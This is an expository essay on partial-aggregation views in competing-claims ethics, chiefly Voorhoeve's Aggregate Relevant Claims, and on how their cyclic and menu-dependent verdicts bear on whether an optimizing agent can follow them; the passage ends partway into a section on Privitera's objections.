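# Cyclic and menu-dependent verdicts in competing-claims ethics, and whether an agent can optimize them

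## What is a competing-claims rule, and what does an optimizer need from it?

Competing-claims ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with whom to help when it is impossible to help everyone. A person has a claim, or moral demand for help, whenever she would be better off under one available option than under another. A pairwise-claims rule is any rule whose basic verdicts compare two options by the competing claims of the people affected.

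Some of these rules can favour B over A, C over B, and A over C. When every option loses to another, it is unclear what it means for an agent to do as well as possible by such a rule.

### Two cases

The usual argument for such a rule starts from a pair of cases, which Mann (2022) sets out in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*. In Life for Headaches, you can either save one person from a premature death or spare N people a mild headache. It seems that you ought to save the life however large N is. In Legs for Arms, you can either save one person from losing her legs or save M people from losing an arm each. But here it seems that you should save the legs if M is small and the arms if M is large enough.

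Full aggregation is the view that you should add up all the claims on each side and satisfy the side with the larger total. It handles Legs for Arms well and Life for Headaches badly. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim to be spared death has strength 100 and a claim to be spared a headache has strength 0.01. Then 10,000 headaches equal one death, and 10,001 outweigh it. Giving the headache a smaller number only increases how many headaches are needed. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off doesn't solve the problem either. Voorhoeve (2015) points out in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* that standard forms of prioritarianism (which adds such weight) and of pluralist egalitarianism (which cares about equality as well as total welfare) still let enough headaches outweigh a death.

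The opposite view is that claims never add up and you should always satisfy the strongest one. On this view, you would save the life in the first case. In the second, you would save one person's legs while a million others each lose an arm, which is hard to accept.

Partial aggregation is the family of views in between, on which weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one, but only if they are close enough to it in strength. Philosophers also call it limited aggregation or the Relevance View, and Brown (2019) calls it the "Close Enough View" in *Is close enough good enough?*. Some evidence suggests that its verdicts appeal to people who have no theory to defend. Voorhoeve reports an online survey that asked 532 people whether enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one life and, separately, whether enough headaches could. Of the respondents, 63.9 percent answered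 that enough cases of paraplegia could but no number of headaches could, 31.2 percent that no number of either could, and 4.1 percent that enough of either could. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so the results are weak evidence about the general public.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The idea predates its best-known formulation. In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Frances Kamm defended a "Principle of Irrelevant Utilities", under which some gains and losses are too small to count in a decision when someone else has far more at stake. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that the number of people affected matters in choosing between a greater and a lesser harm only if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater.

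Alex Voorhoeve turned this into an explicit procedure, Aggregate Relevant Claims or ARC, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). It has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. Someone for whom nothing is at stake has none.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help, and also the worse off she would be without it.
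4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. You should choose an option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, with each claim weighted by its strength.

The fourth part is the distinctive one. One simple way to make "strong enough" exact is a ratio, the relevance threshold ρ. A claim counts if its strength is at least ρ times that of the strongest competing claim, and otherwise it contributes nothing. With ρ = 0.2 and the invented strengths from above, a claim in Life for Headaches needs a strength of at least 20 to count against the life. A headache has a strength of only 0.01, so the totals are 100 for the life and 0 for the headaches, whatever N is. If instead the claim to keep one's legs has strength 60 and the claim to keep an arm has strength 30, the arm claim counts because it exceeds the required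 12. The totals are then 60 for the legs and 30 × M for the arms, so the options tie when M is 2 and the arms win when M is 3 or more.

Voorhoeve bases the threshold for relevance on what a person may permissibly do for herself. Her claim is relevant if, when she must choose between meeting it and meeting a stranger's stronger claim, she could permissibly put herself first while having as much concern for herself as morality allows. She may cure her own paraplegia rather than a stranger's terminal illness, though it would be admirable to cure the stranger, but she may not let the stranger die to cure her own headache. This test gives the threshold a basis other than the verdicts it is meant to explain, but people can still dispute where the threshold lies. In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve disputes Kamm's later judgment that even 10,000 people's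 claims to a cure for paraplegia cannot outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death, and he calls the corresponding policy for a public health service absurd.

Voorhoeve applies the rule only to public action against naturally occurring harms, and only when the outcomes are certain. He also assumes that each option gives a person either the best or the worst outcome feasible for her, so she has just two possible welfare levels and her claim has one fixed strength. With a third level, what she stands to gain would depend on which two options one was comparing. He further assumes that the claims in favour of any one option are either all relevant or all irrelevant.

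That last restriction is ambiguous, as Tomlin (2017) shows in *On Limited Aggregation* using mixed groups. Suppose Group A contains some people facing death and some facing a mild impairment, while everyone in Group B faces a severe impairment. Mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death. The mild claims in Group A therefore don't count if they are compared with the strongest claim anywhere in the choice, but they do if they are compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Mann adopts the second reading, which also fits Voorhoeve's wording better, but Tomlin shows a problem with it. Suppose Group A is one dying person, Group B is ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten have the better case. If equal numbers of mildly impaired people then join both groups, those in Group A count, while those in Group B do not because they compete with a death. With enough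 of them the verdict flips, although both sides received the same addition. This problem cannot arise within Voorhoeve's own limits, but the cycles can, because they appear even when each group is uniform.

### Menus, rankings and cycles

In choice theory, a menu is the set of options available in a choice, such as tea, coffee and water. A choice function is a rule that assigns to every menu the option or options one may choose from it. Examples are "coffee if there is any, otherwise tea, otherwise water" and "whatever is cheapest".

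Many choice functions rest on comparisons between pairs of options. Economists usually require these comparisons to be complete and transitive, which Collins, in *Rationality*, introduces as separate assumptions. Comparisons are complete if they rank every pair, with a verdict of better, worse or equal. They are transitive if a relation that holds between A and B and between B and C always holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cleo, Ann is taller than Cleo. "Beats" in rock, paper, scissors is not transitive, because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beat paper. A chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting point in this way is called a cycle.

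Ranking options from best to worst, with ties allowed, requires both properties. In rock, paper, scissors, every pair of different moves has a definite winner, but the moves can't be ranked because they beat each other in a cycle.

### What an optimizer does

An optimizer, in the standard sense, is any procedure that scores each option and picks an option with the highest score. A firm that maximizes profit is an optimizer, and so is a route planner that minimizes travel time, which amounts to giving faster routes higher scores.

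The method is simple because scores are numbers, which are already ordered. If B scores higher than A, and C scores higher than B, then C scores higher than A, so no assignment of scores can reproduce a cycle. For example, scoring rock, paper and scissors by strength would require paper above rock, scissors above paper and rock above scissors, and no three numbers fit. Conversely, the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state that a complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options is always enough to construct scores.

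Choosing the scores first would not avoid this problem, because the scores have to reflect the rule's verdicts. In modern utility theory, preference is the basic notion, and theorists build the utility function to reflect a preference ordering, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If the scores were chosen without regard to the rule's verdicts, the optimizer would be maximizing something other than the rule.

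A score also has to apply to an option by itself, whatever the alternatives are. Partial aggregation faces an objection here that doesn't depend on cycles. The draft paper *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* describes a case in which a googol people (10 to the power of 100) each wait a few extra minutes for an opera to start. Someone who thinks this delay matters enormously has little reason to trust the intuition that saving a collapsed stagehand takes priority. Someone who thinks it matters little, even when no weightier interest is at stake, seems committed to the view that what happens to separate people never adds up. The remaining answer is that it depends on the alternatives, so the delay matters very little if it saved the stagehand and a great deal if it was due to mere carelessness. The paper rejects this answer as baffling, arguing that we can judge how much a leaking sink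 matters without knowing what it would cost to repair.

A defender of ARC can reasonably reply that a theory about whom we ought to save need not put any value on a googol of delays considered alone. As Tomlin observes, the views of Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve are of this kind, whereas Larry Temkin's related view is about which outcomes are better. But an optimizer works with the sort of value that such a theory can omit, so the reply defends the theory while making it harder to optimize.

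### Cyclic preferences and incomplete ones

People often confuse two failures. A rule may leave some options uncompared, or it may compare every pair of options but give results that can't be put in a ranked order.

Missing comparisons are familiar from ordinary life. Suppose somebody is choosing between a career as a judge and a career as a cellist, and neither seems better. The two need not be equally good, because if they were, an extra hundred dollars a year for the judge ought to settle the choice, and it may well not. The better-paid judge's job is then better than the ordinary one, while the cellist's career is neither better nor worse than either. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, draws the general lesson that if C is not worse than B, and B is not worse than A, C might still be worse than A. In the career example, "not worse than" is therefore not transitive, while "better than" is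 still transitive but leaves some pairs of options unranked.

ARC has no such gaps. For any two options within its scope, adding up the strengths of the relevant claims for each option gives two totals, and either one is greater or they are equal. (Imprecise strengths could create gaps, but that would be a further difficulty.) ARC's verdicts on pairs are therefore complete, but they are not transitive, because they can form a cycle.

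If an agent's strict preferences contain no cycle, it can always choose an option from a finite menu that no other option beats, however many gaps its preferences have. It can start with any option and keep moving to one that beats the current option. Without a cycle, it never returns to an option it has left, so the search must stop at an option that nothing beats. If the menu consists of just three options that form a cycle, the same search never stops.

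Incompleteness and cycles also have different remedies. An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences can complete its ranking one consistent verdict at a time and keep all its existing preferences. If the preferences form a cycle, the agent can get a ranking only by dropping at least one of the rule's existing verdicts.

### A contrast: leximin

Special concern for people who are badly off doesn't make these problems inevitable. Leximin has at least as much of that concern, and it ranks all outcomes. It compares two outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person in each. If those levels are equal, it compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on. It therefore ranks an outcome with welfare levels 2, 5 and 5 above one with levels 2, 4 and 9, since the lowest levels tie and 5 is more than 4. John Rawls endorsed leximin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's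 *Social Choice Theory*, though he applied it to what he called primary goods rather than to welfare. Maximin is the simpler version that compares only the worst-off person in each outcome.

Leximin lists each outcome's welfare levels in ascending order and compares the lists as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry where they differ. This ranking is transitive because dictionary order is transitive and an outcome's list stays the same whatever it is compared with. On a finite menu, an optimizer can score each option by counting how many others it beats.

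The strength of a person's claim depends partly on how much they would gain, and a gain is a difference between two options. Suppose we can either raise Ann from 10 to 12 or raise Ben from 30 to 90. Leximin favors helping Ann, because it ranks levels of 12 and 30 above levels of 10 and 90. But Ben may well have the stronger claim. Voorhoeve notes that a large gain for someone moderately well off can ground a stronger claim than a small gain for someone badly off.

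Leximin also contradicts one of the two opening judgments. In Legs for Arms, the person who loses her legs is the worst off, assuming that losing one's legs is worse than losing an arm. An optimizer with leximin as its objective would therefore save her legs no matter how many other people would each lose an arm as a result.

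## Why do the pairwise verdicts run in a circle?

To turn Life for Headaches into a cycle, it is enough to add a third group of people whose claims are weaker than a claim to be saved from death but stronger than a claim to be spared a headache. Mann calls this case Expanded Life for Headaches. It offers a choice between three rescues, only one of which you can carry out:

- A saves a single person's life.
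- B spares 100 people a serious injury.
- C spares a million people a headache.

Mann assumes that headaches are relevant to serious injuries but not to a death, and that serious injuries are relevant to a death. She also assumes that 100 injuries outweigh a death and that 1,000 headaches outweigh an injury. We can satisfy these assumptions with invented numbers by giving a claim strength 100 if a death is at stake, 10 if a serious injury is, and 0.1 if a headache is, and setting the relevance threshold ρ to 0.005.

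| Choice | Strength the weaker claims need | Strength they have | Totals of relevant claims | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5 | 10 | A 100, B 1,000 | B |
| B or C | 0.05 | 0.1 | B 1,000, C 100,000 | C |
| A or C | 0.5 | 0.1 | A 100, C 0 | A |

So B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. The verdicts form a cycle because the headaches add up to 100,000 when C is compared with B but count for nothing when C is compared with A. If the headaches counted in both comparisons, C would beat A by 100,000 to 100, and the options would rank C, B, A from best to worst.

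Mann explains the zero by distinguishing two ways one reason can defeat another. A reason outweighs another if both have force and the first has more. A reason disables another if it removes the other's force in that situation. The claim to be saved from death disables the headache claims, so adding more headaches wouldn't help C. A billion headaches would still total 0 against the death, but would count in full against the injuries.

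With these strengths, the cycle appears at any threshold above 0.001 and up to 0.01. At 0.001 or below, headaches count even against a death, and the ranking is C, B, A. Above 0.01 and up to 0.1, headaches don't count against serious injuries, and the ranking is B, A, C. Above 0.1, injuries don't count against a death either, and the ranking is A, B, C. Choosing a threshold outside the cyclic range avoids the cycle in this case, but cycles then appear in other cases.

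### "Close enough" is not transitive

One claim can be close enough in strength to a second for the two to be relevant to each other, and the second close enough to a third, even when the first and third are too far apart. Nearness works the same way. Suppose three houses stand in a row, each ten minutes' walk from the next, and "near" means within fifteen minutes' walk. The middle house is near both of the others, but the outer two are not near each other.

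Brown proves that this happens at every threshold ρ strictly between 0 and 1. Take three claims with strengths 1, ρ and ρ². The second claim is exactly ρ times as strong as the first, and the third is exactly ρ times as strong as the second, so each is relevant to the one before it. But the third is only ρ² times as strong as the first, and ρ² is less than ρ, so the third is not relevant to the first.

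A few people are enough to create a cycle from these claims. Suppose ρ is ½, so the strengths are 1, ½ and ¼. One person has a claim of strength 1, three have claims of ½, and seven have claims of ¼. The three beat the one by 1.5 to 1, and the seven beat the three by 1.75 to 1.5. But the one beats the seven by 1 to 0, because claims of ¼ are less than half as strong as a claim of 1 and so don't count against it. The same construction works for any other threshold between 0 and 1 if the groups are large enough.

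The proof does not apply when the threshold ρ is 0 or 1. If ρ is 0, every claim counts, and the rule is full aggregation, which gives the wrong answer in Life for Headaches. If ρ is 1, a claim counts only if no competing claim is stronger, so numbers matter only between people with equally strong claims. This gives the wrong answer in Legs for Arms. Any fixed ratio that gives the intuitive answer in both cases will therefore produce cycles somewhere.

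The cycle may need more than three options. Mann notes that the weakest claim relevant to a death could be stronger than the strongest claim to which a headache is relevant. With the strengths above and a threshold of 0.2, for example, a claim needs a strength of at least 20 to count against a death, while a headache counts only against claims of 0.5 or less, so no single kind of injury meets both conditions. But adding four intermediate groups, with claims of strength 20, 4, 0.8 and 0.16, makes each kind of claim relevant to the next stronger kind. With enough people in each group, the six options then form a cycle.

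To rule out cycles of this kind, a defender of the Relevance View would have to say that no chain of relevant claims, however long, connects a headache to a death. There would then be some level of severity between the two such that claims below it are never relevant to claims above it. No number of claims just below that level could outweigh a single claim just above it, even if the two harms were almost indistinguishable. Mann doubts that this would still be a version of the Relevance View, and it does seem to abandon the original thought that claims of similar strength can add up against each other.

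A gradual threshold doesn't remove the cycle either. Mann mentions a proposal by the philosopher Alec Walen in which a claim loses weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows, reaching zero at the threshold. Suppose injuries keep half their weight against a death, and headaches keep half of theirs against an injury. B still beats A by 500 to 100, C beats B by 50,000 to 1,000, and A beats C by 100 to 0.

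### A cycle with no adding up

Brown's second result is that even someone who refuses to add claims together can face cycles. Every example so far has involved adding, with large groups with small claims defeating smaller groups with bigger ones.

One rule compares two outcomes by the largest loss that either would impose on any one person, and recommends avoiding that loss. In other words, it always satisfies the strongest claim, where a claim's strength is just the amount the person stands to gain. Now suppose three people face three possible outcomes.

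| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| b | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | ½ |

If you choose b rather than a, Ann and Ben each gain ½, but Cleo loses 1. Her loss is larger than either gain, so the rule ranks a above b. If you choose c rather than b, Ann and Cleo each gain ½ and Ben loses 1, so b ranks above c. If you choose a rather than c, Ben and Cleo each gain ½ and Ann loses 1, so c ranks above a. The verdicts form a cycle, even though the rule doesn't add up different people's gains or losses.

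Utilitarianism and leximin both treat the three outcomes as equally good, because each has one person at 0, one at ½ and one at 1. The totals are the same, and so are the lists of welfare levels that leximin compares. The losses differ because a person's loss depends on their own welfare in the two outcomes being compared, and the lists don't show who has which level.

The table also shows that any impartial rule for comparing pairs must either call all three outcomes equal or produce a cycle. A rule is impartial if swapping people's names never changes its verdict. The moves from a to b, from b to c, and from c to a all give two people ½ each and take 1 from the third. They differ only in who gains and who loses, so an impartial rule must treat them alike. Majority voting is also impartial, and it produces the reverse cycle because two of the three people prefer b to a, two prefer c to b,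 and two prefer a to c.

ARC's test of relevance gives the same verdicts as the largest-loss rule here if ρ is greater than ½, because claims of ½ then don't count against a claim of 1. If ρ is ½ or less, they do count, and each comparison is a tie at 1 to 1. With a smaller threshold, a cycle takes more people. Suppose seven people stand at evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, and a move raises six of them by one-sixth each and drops the seventh from the top to the bottom. One-sixth is less than 0.2, so at a threshold of 0.2 only the large loss counts, and seven such outcomes form a cycle. At 0.005, the same pattern takes 202 people. Voorhoeve's own statement of ARC doesn't cover these cases, since he allows each person only two possible welfare levels. But anyone who extends the rule to ordinary policy choices, where people can gain or lose many different amounts, must deal with them.

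### Can goodness run in a circle?

"B beats A" could mean that B is the better outcome, or only that you ought to choose B when the alternative is A. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" can itself fail to be transitive. His *Rethinking the Good* (2014), a short version of his book of the same name, contrasts two conceptions of what makes an outcome good.

On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, describes a version in which a number, or a range of numbers, can represent how good each outcome is. If each outcome has a single number, "better than" must be transitive, which is also why an optimizer's scores can't reproduce a cycle. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in assessing an outcome can depend on which alternative you compare it with. The number of headaches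 might matter when you compare C with B but not when you compare C with A. Temkin finds both views very plausible, and he thinks that transitivity is in doubt if the Essentially Comparative View is right.

Handfield (2016), in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that comparative value gives transitivity's opponents much less support than Temkin supposes. One of his examples is an invented property: one thing is "more fleepish" than another if it is at least two inches taller, and otherwise the two are unranked. No object has a degree of fleepishness of its own, but the comparison is still transitive. If one object is at least two inches taller than a second, and the second is at least two inches taller than a third, the first is at least four inches taller than the third.

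Handfield also considers whether an outcome's value might depend on which other outcomes are available. If it does, a full comparison would read "X is better than Y when these are the options", and a fair test of transitivity would keep the options fixed, but Temkin's examples combine verdicts from different sets of options. Temkin wants verdicts to carry over between sets, so that someone who finds apples better than bananas and bananas better than carrots can conclude that apples are better than carrots. Handfield replies that if value depends on the options, an even more basic principle may fail across sets, namely that if X is better than Y, then Y is not better than X.

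Handfield takes an example from population ethics. One population is small and very happy. A second, mixed population contains the same happy people plus others with modest but worthwhile lives. A third, equal population has as many people as the second, all equally well off. Each is less happy than the original people, but total wellbeing is much higher. On a strong version of Temkin's verdicts, when only two populations are available, the small one is better than the equal one, the equal one is better than the mixed one, and the mixed one is better than the small one. When all three are available, whichever is best must be better than the one that beat it in a pair. So a verdict may reverse when the options change, and Handfield thinks it is a mistake to combine verdicts from different sets of options into a cycle.

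This defence of transitivity does less for pairwise-claims rules. If the verdict on two options depends on those two options alone, then it doesn't shift when the set of options changes, and there is no reversal to appeal to. Handfield has an example of this kind as well. One thing is "more ertnog" than another if it is taller by at least two inches, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier. Take three objects:

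| Object | Height (inches) | Mass (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 11 | 5 |
| Medium | 12 | 4 |
| Tall | 13 | 3 |

Short is more ertnog than Medium, and Medium is more ertnog than Tall, because the first object in each pair is heavier. But Tall is more ertnog than Short because it is two inches taller. The relation is cyclic even though it depends only on the objects' own heights and masses. So comparative value is neither sufficient nor necessary for a cycle.

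Handfield thinks that if value is comparative, we probably have to accept either that some outcomes are incomparable or that betterness isn't transitive. He prefers incomparability, which many philosophers already accept. Accepting it here would mean revising ARC so that neither option beats the other in at least one pair, such as A and C. But the judgment that you ought to save a life rather than spare any number of people a headache was one of the two reasons for adopting partial aggregation.

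### Fixed values that still produce cycles

Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, draws a broader conclusion from the ertnog example. Temkin's argument from internal goodness to transitivity assumes that a single number can represent how good an outcome is. If goodness has several dimensions, as an object has both height and mass, then comparisons between outcomes can form a cycle even though each outcome's values stay fixed. Whether they do depends on how one combines the dimensions.

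Muñoz's first example is majority rule. Three friends must all have the same snack. Apples would give them 10, 0 and 1 units of satisfaction, bananas 5, 2 and 0, and cherries 0, 1 and 2. If you add up the units, apples come first with 11, bananas second with 7 and cherries third with 3. But if you choose between each pair by what is better for most of the friends, apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries and cherries beat apples. The units of satisfaction are the same in every comparison. Muñoz doesn't recommend majority rule as a moral principle, since it ignores how much each person gains or loses. He asks whether there is a rule different enough from addition to produce cycles and different enough from majority rule to be plausible.

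One candidate comes from what philosophers call a spectrum argument. Suppose there are 100 populations. The first has 10 to the power of 11 people, each with a quality of life of 100. Each later population is ten times as large as the one before, and its members' quality of life is one point lower, so the last is enormous and its members' lives are barely worth living. Muñoz suggests comparing populations by average quality of life if their averages differ by 99 points or more, and by total welfare otherwise. Every population then beats the one before it, but the first beats the last. The average and the total are fixed features of each population, so this is a cycle on the Internal Aspects View.

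ARC has almost exactly this form when everyone in a group has an equally strong claim. If the claims in one group are less than ρ times as strong as those in the other, the group with the stronger claims wins. Otherwise, the group whose claims have the greater total strength wins. In Expanded Life for Headaches, each claim has a strength of 100 in A, 10 in B and 0.1 in C, and the totals are 100, 1,000 and 100,000. These numbers are the same in every comparison, and the cycle comes from the rule for combining them.

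Muñoz's account also suggests a reply to those who find it baffling that a short delay at the opera could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether it saved a stagehand. How bad the delay is for each person can stay the same across comparisons. Only its bearing on the choice changes, because in some comparisons a more important consideration makes it irrelevant.

Muñoz and Temkin may disagree only about how to describe the verdicts. Muñoz acknowledges that one can translate a theory with many fixed dimensions into a theory with a single value that shifts with the alternative, without changing any verdicts. John Broome holds that two theories of value are equivalent if they always agree about which things are at least as good as which. Muñoz suspects that this is wrong, because he thinks a large amount of welfare is a good feature of a population whatever one compares it with,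 and a theory should not have to deny this whenever some other feature decides the matter. That seems right about headaches too, since relieving a million of them is a good thing about C even when a life is at stake. But an optimizer needs a ranking, and neither description can supply one.

### Cycles in what one ought to do

A defender of ARC can also apply it only to what we ought to do, and combine it with an ordinary ranking of outcomes. Someone might rank C best because it contains the most total relief, B second and A worst. She could still think it would wrong the dying person to cure headaches instead of saving that person's life. She would then hold that she ought to choose A over C, although she ranks C as the better outcome. Her verdicts about what she ought to do would run in a circle even though her ranking of outcomes does not.

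Mann asks which option is more "choiceworthy", and she argues that a defender of partial aggregation should think of a person's claim as a reason to choose one option rather than some particular alternative. On this view, the three verdicts do not conflict. Someone who chose between A and B on Monday, B and C on Tuesday, and A and C on Wednesday, each time with different people in need, could do what she ought on all three days. The difficulty comes when A, B and C are all available at once, and philosophers disagree about which to choose.

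These cycles are a large part of the critics' case against the Relevance View. Mann says that Alastair Norcross and Derek Parfit both raised them as a problem for the view and discussed cases similar to hers. She thinks cycles matter because each option seems to be made impermissible by the one that beats it. If you choose A, you ought to have chosen B. If you choose B, you ought to have chosen C, and if you choose C, you ought to have chosen A. A moral theory that forbids every available option fails to guide the person choosing. Liao and Lim report that Norcross and Tomlin also object that the cycles violate transitivity, a principle of rational choice.

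Michael Huemer's criticism starts from the judgments that lead people to partial aggregation. He takes "better than" to be transitive because of what the words mean. If it is transitive, and if B is better than A and C is better than B, then enough headaches are worse than a death, and the common judgment about Life for Headaches is false. The cycle alone can't establish this, because giving up the judgment that B beats A, or that C beats B, would also restore a ranking. According to Mann, Huemer also argues that the intuitions against full aggregation are unreliable. That would be a reason to give up the verdict for A over C and keep the other two.

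The argument from the meaning of "better" does not directly count against someone who applies ARC only to what we ought to do, but Norcross and Parfit's objection does, because it concerns permissible choice and does not depend on a premise about goodness. A defender cannot answer this objection by giving up aggregation and always satisfying the strongest claim, since that rule also produces a cycle for Ann, Ben and Cleo.

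## Why does the answer depend on which other options are available?

A rescuer who can carry out any one of the three rescues gets no answer from the pairwise verdicts, because each option loses to another. Voorhoeve gets an answer by changing how ARC tests for relevance when there are more than two options. The rescuer tests each claim once, against the strongest claim that competes with it anywhere in the menu, and then chooses the option with the greatest total of claims that pass. Under this approach, which Mann calls global relevance, a claim counts in favour of its option against either every alternative or none.

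With the same claim strengths and threshold as before, the totals are:

| Menu | A (one life) | B (100 injuries) | C (a million headaches) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | B |
| B, C | – | 1,000 | 100,000 | C |

When A is available, a headache would need a strength of 0.5 to count, so C's total is 0 and B wins. If the rescuer then learns that the dying person is beyond help, only B and C remain. The strongest claim competing with a headache is now an injury, so the headaches count and C wins by 100,000 to 1,000. The rescuer should now leave the injured people and cure the headaches, because she has lost an option that she wasn't going to take.

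The rival approach is pairwise relevance, which Mann calls "binary relevance". You test a claim separately against each alternative, by comparing it with the strongest claim that alternative would satisfy. The verdict on two options is then the same whatever else is on the menu, but an option no longer has a single total. Mann points out that you can treat a global reason as adding value to an option, and then choose the option with the most value. This doesn't work for pairwise reasons, because the headaches count for C against B but not against A.

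### Contraction consistency

Voorhoeve's extension violates contraction consistency, which requires that if you may choose an option from a menu, you may still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Choosing the tallest, for example, satisfies this condition, because the tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her own class. Voorhoeve's extension permits B when A, B and C are available but forbids it when only B and C are. He notes that Alastair Norcross, Derek Parfit and John Halstead raise this objection.

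Choosing A or C from the full menu wouldn't have helped. If the rule permitted A, it would also have to permit A when only A and B were available, but B wins that comparison. If it permitted C, it would also have to permit C when only A and C were available, but A wins that comparison.

Brown proves that any rule that always permits at least one option and satisfies contraction consistency must be free of pairwise cycles. If the options in a cycle form a menu, the rule has to permit one of them, say X. But some other option Y in the cycle beats X, so the rule forbids X when X and Y are the only options. This violates contraction consistency, which requires X to remain permissible when other options are removed.

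So anyone who accepts the three verdicts in the running example must either say that every available option is wrong or let an option's permissibility depend on what else is in the menu. This applies to pairwise relevance as well as global relevance. Pairwise relevance keeps each two-way verdict fixed, but any rule that permits an option when the whole cycle is available will forbid that option in some smaller menu.

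### Does the rule contradict itself?

The economist Amartya Sen has an example in which a sensible person violates contraction consistency. A guest likes cake and wants as big a slice as possible, but thinks it rude to take the biggest. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. If the large slice is gone before the plate reaches her, the medium slice is now the biggest, so she takes the small one. Removing a slice she would never have taken changes her choice between the other two.

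Voorhoeve defends ARC in a similar way, and Mann finds the defence convincing as a reply to the charge of inconsistency. Changing the menu changes the morally significant properties of the options that remain. If A is available, choosing C means curing headaches while someone dies whom you could have saved. On this view, C with A available and C without it are different options, so it is unsurprising if a rule treats them differently.

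This relabelling also removes the cycle. The two versions of C are ranked separately, so "C with no life at stake" beats B, B beats A, and A beats "C with a life at stake". Their totals are 100,000, 1,000, 100 and 0 respectively, which gives an ordinary ranking of the four options. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, observes that the argument even guarantees a best option in every feasible menu, since no feasible menu contains both versions of the same option.

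In Brown's formal version of the defence, you choose a pair consisting of an option and the menu it comes from. C from {A, B, C} is then one object and C from {B, C} is another. Contraction consistency can't fail, because no object ever appears in two menus. But Brown concedes that almost any rule passes this test. Even a rule requiring you to cure the headaches if the number of options is even and save the life if it is odd would pass, since it never gives two verdicts on the same pair. So the defence shows that ARC doesn't contradict itself, but it gives no reason to think that ARC is right about which changes in the menu matter.

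Examples like Sen's might seem to supply that reason by showing that menu-dependence is common and harmless. Satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, can also be menu-dependent. Suppose a diner accepts any restaurant that is at least as good as the average of those on offer. If the restaurants score 2, 6 and 10, the average is 6, so the diner accepts the middle one. If the worst one closes, the average rises to 8, and the diner no longer accepts the restaurant that scores 6.

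Brown doesn't find the comparison with etiquette and satisficing convincing, and two differences support him. The polite guest's restraint benefits whoever eats the largest slice, but when an agent following ARC disregards the headaches and chooses B, the dying person gains nothing. The satisficing diner can also justify her choice by saying she didn't need the best restaurant. ARC is meant to be an account of what you ought to do, and a similar answer wouldn't be an adequate explanation to a million people with headaches.

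### Respect for the person with the most at stake

In Voorhoeve's example, you can save one person from death, a thousand people from paraplegia, or a billion people from losing a finger. On his assumptions, the pairwise verdicts form the same kind of cycle as before. Under ARC, you should prevent the paraplegia when all three options are available, but save the fingers when you can't save the dying person.

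His critics object that this gives you a reason to investigate something that seems not to matter. If you don't know whether the dying person can be saved, you ought to try to find out, although you won't save him either way. They also think the verdict fits badly with the reasons for the view. You are supposed to disregard the fingers out of respect for what the dying person stands to lose. It is strange if that respect never requires you to save him, only to help one group of other people rather than another.

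Voorhoeve replies with his Spare Room Case. You have a spare room, and the government is asking for volunteers to house asylum seekers for several months. Taking someone in would do a great deal of good but disrupt your life, so you may refuse, and you decide to. Then an acquaintance asks to stay for a few months. You once stayed with him for about as long and promised to return the favour. You may not break the promise just to protect your privacy, but you may break it to house an asylum seeker. Since your life will now be disrupted anyway, you would rather do more good, so you take in the asylum seeker.

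The case has both features that seemed odd. If you can't remember whether your acquaintance asked to stay, you should look for his email, even though you would turn him down. The promise also rules out living alone, so it affects what you ought to do even though he gains nothing from it. Voorhoeve thinks the dying person's claim works the same way. Saving a billion fingers rather than his life would be disrespectful to him, but saving a thousand people from paraplegia would not, so his claim rules out only the first option.

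This is a good answer to the complaint about investigating options that you won't take. It does less to justify ARC's violation of contraction consistency, because the Spare Room Case doesn't contain one. You may take in the asylum seeker whether or not your acquaintance writes, but his letter makes it wrong to live alone. ARC, by contrast, requires preventing the paraplegia when the dying person can be saved and forbids it when he can't.

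The case bears more directly on a second condition, which Brown calls expansion consistency. Under this condition, if you may choose one option from a menu, you may also choose any other option in the menu that does at least as well in a direct comparison with it. In the running example, Voorhoeve's rule permits B. To satisfy the condition, it would also have to permit C, which beats B, and then A, which beats C. It permits only B, so it violates both expansion and contraction consistency, as does any rule that picks a single option from a cycle. Brown is willing to permit every option in the cycle, including the headaches.

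In the Spare Room Case, you may live alone if your only other option is to take in the asylum seeker. After the letter arrives, you may take in the asylum seeker but may not live alone. If being permissible in a two-way choice is enough for an option to do "at least as well", then common sense violates expansion consistency here, and it's hard to use that condition as an objection to ARC. Someone could reply that housing the asylum seeker is the better option even in the two-way choice, and that you may decline only because of the burden on you. A public official choosing between groups of strangers bears no such burden, so the case may not apply to the official's choice.

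### Why should the people with headaches give way?

Voorhoeve tries to solve two problems that result from ARC's cyclic pattern of choice, but Privitera argues that the attempt fails. The first problem arises when all three groups need help at once and each option loses to another. The second is that an agent who chooses this way may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable but together leave the agent worse off.

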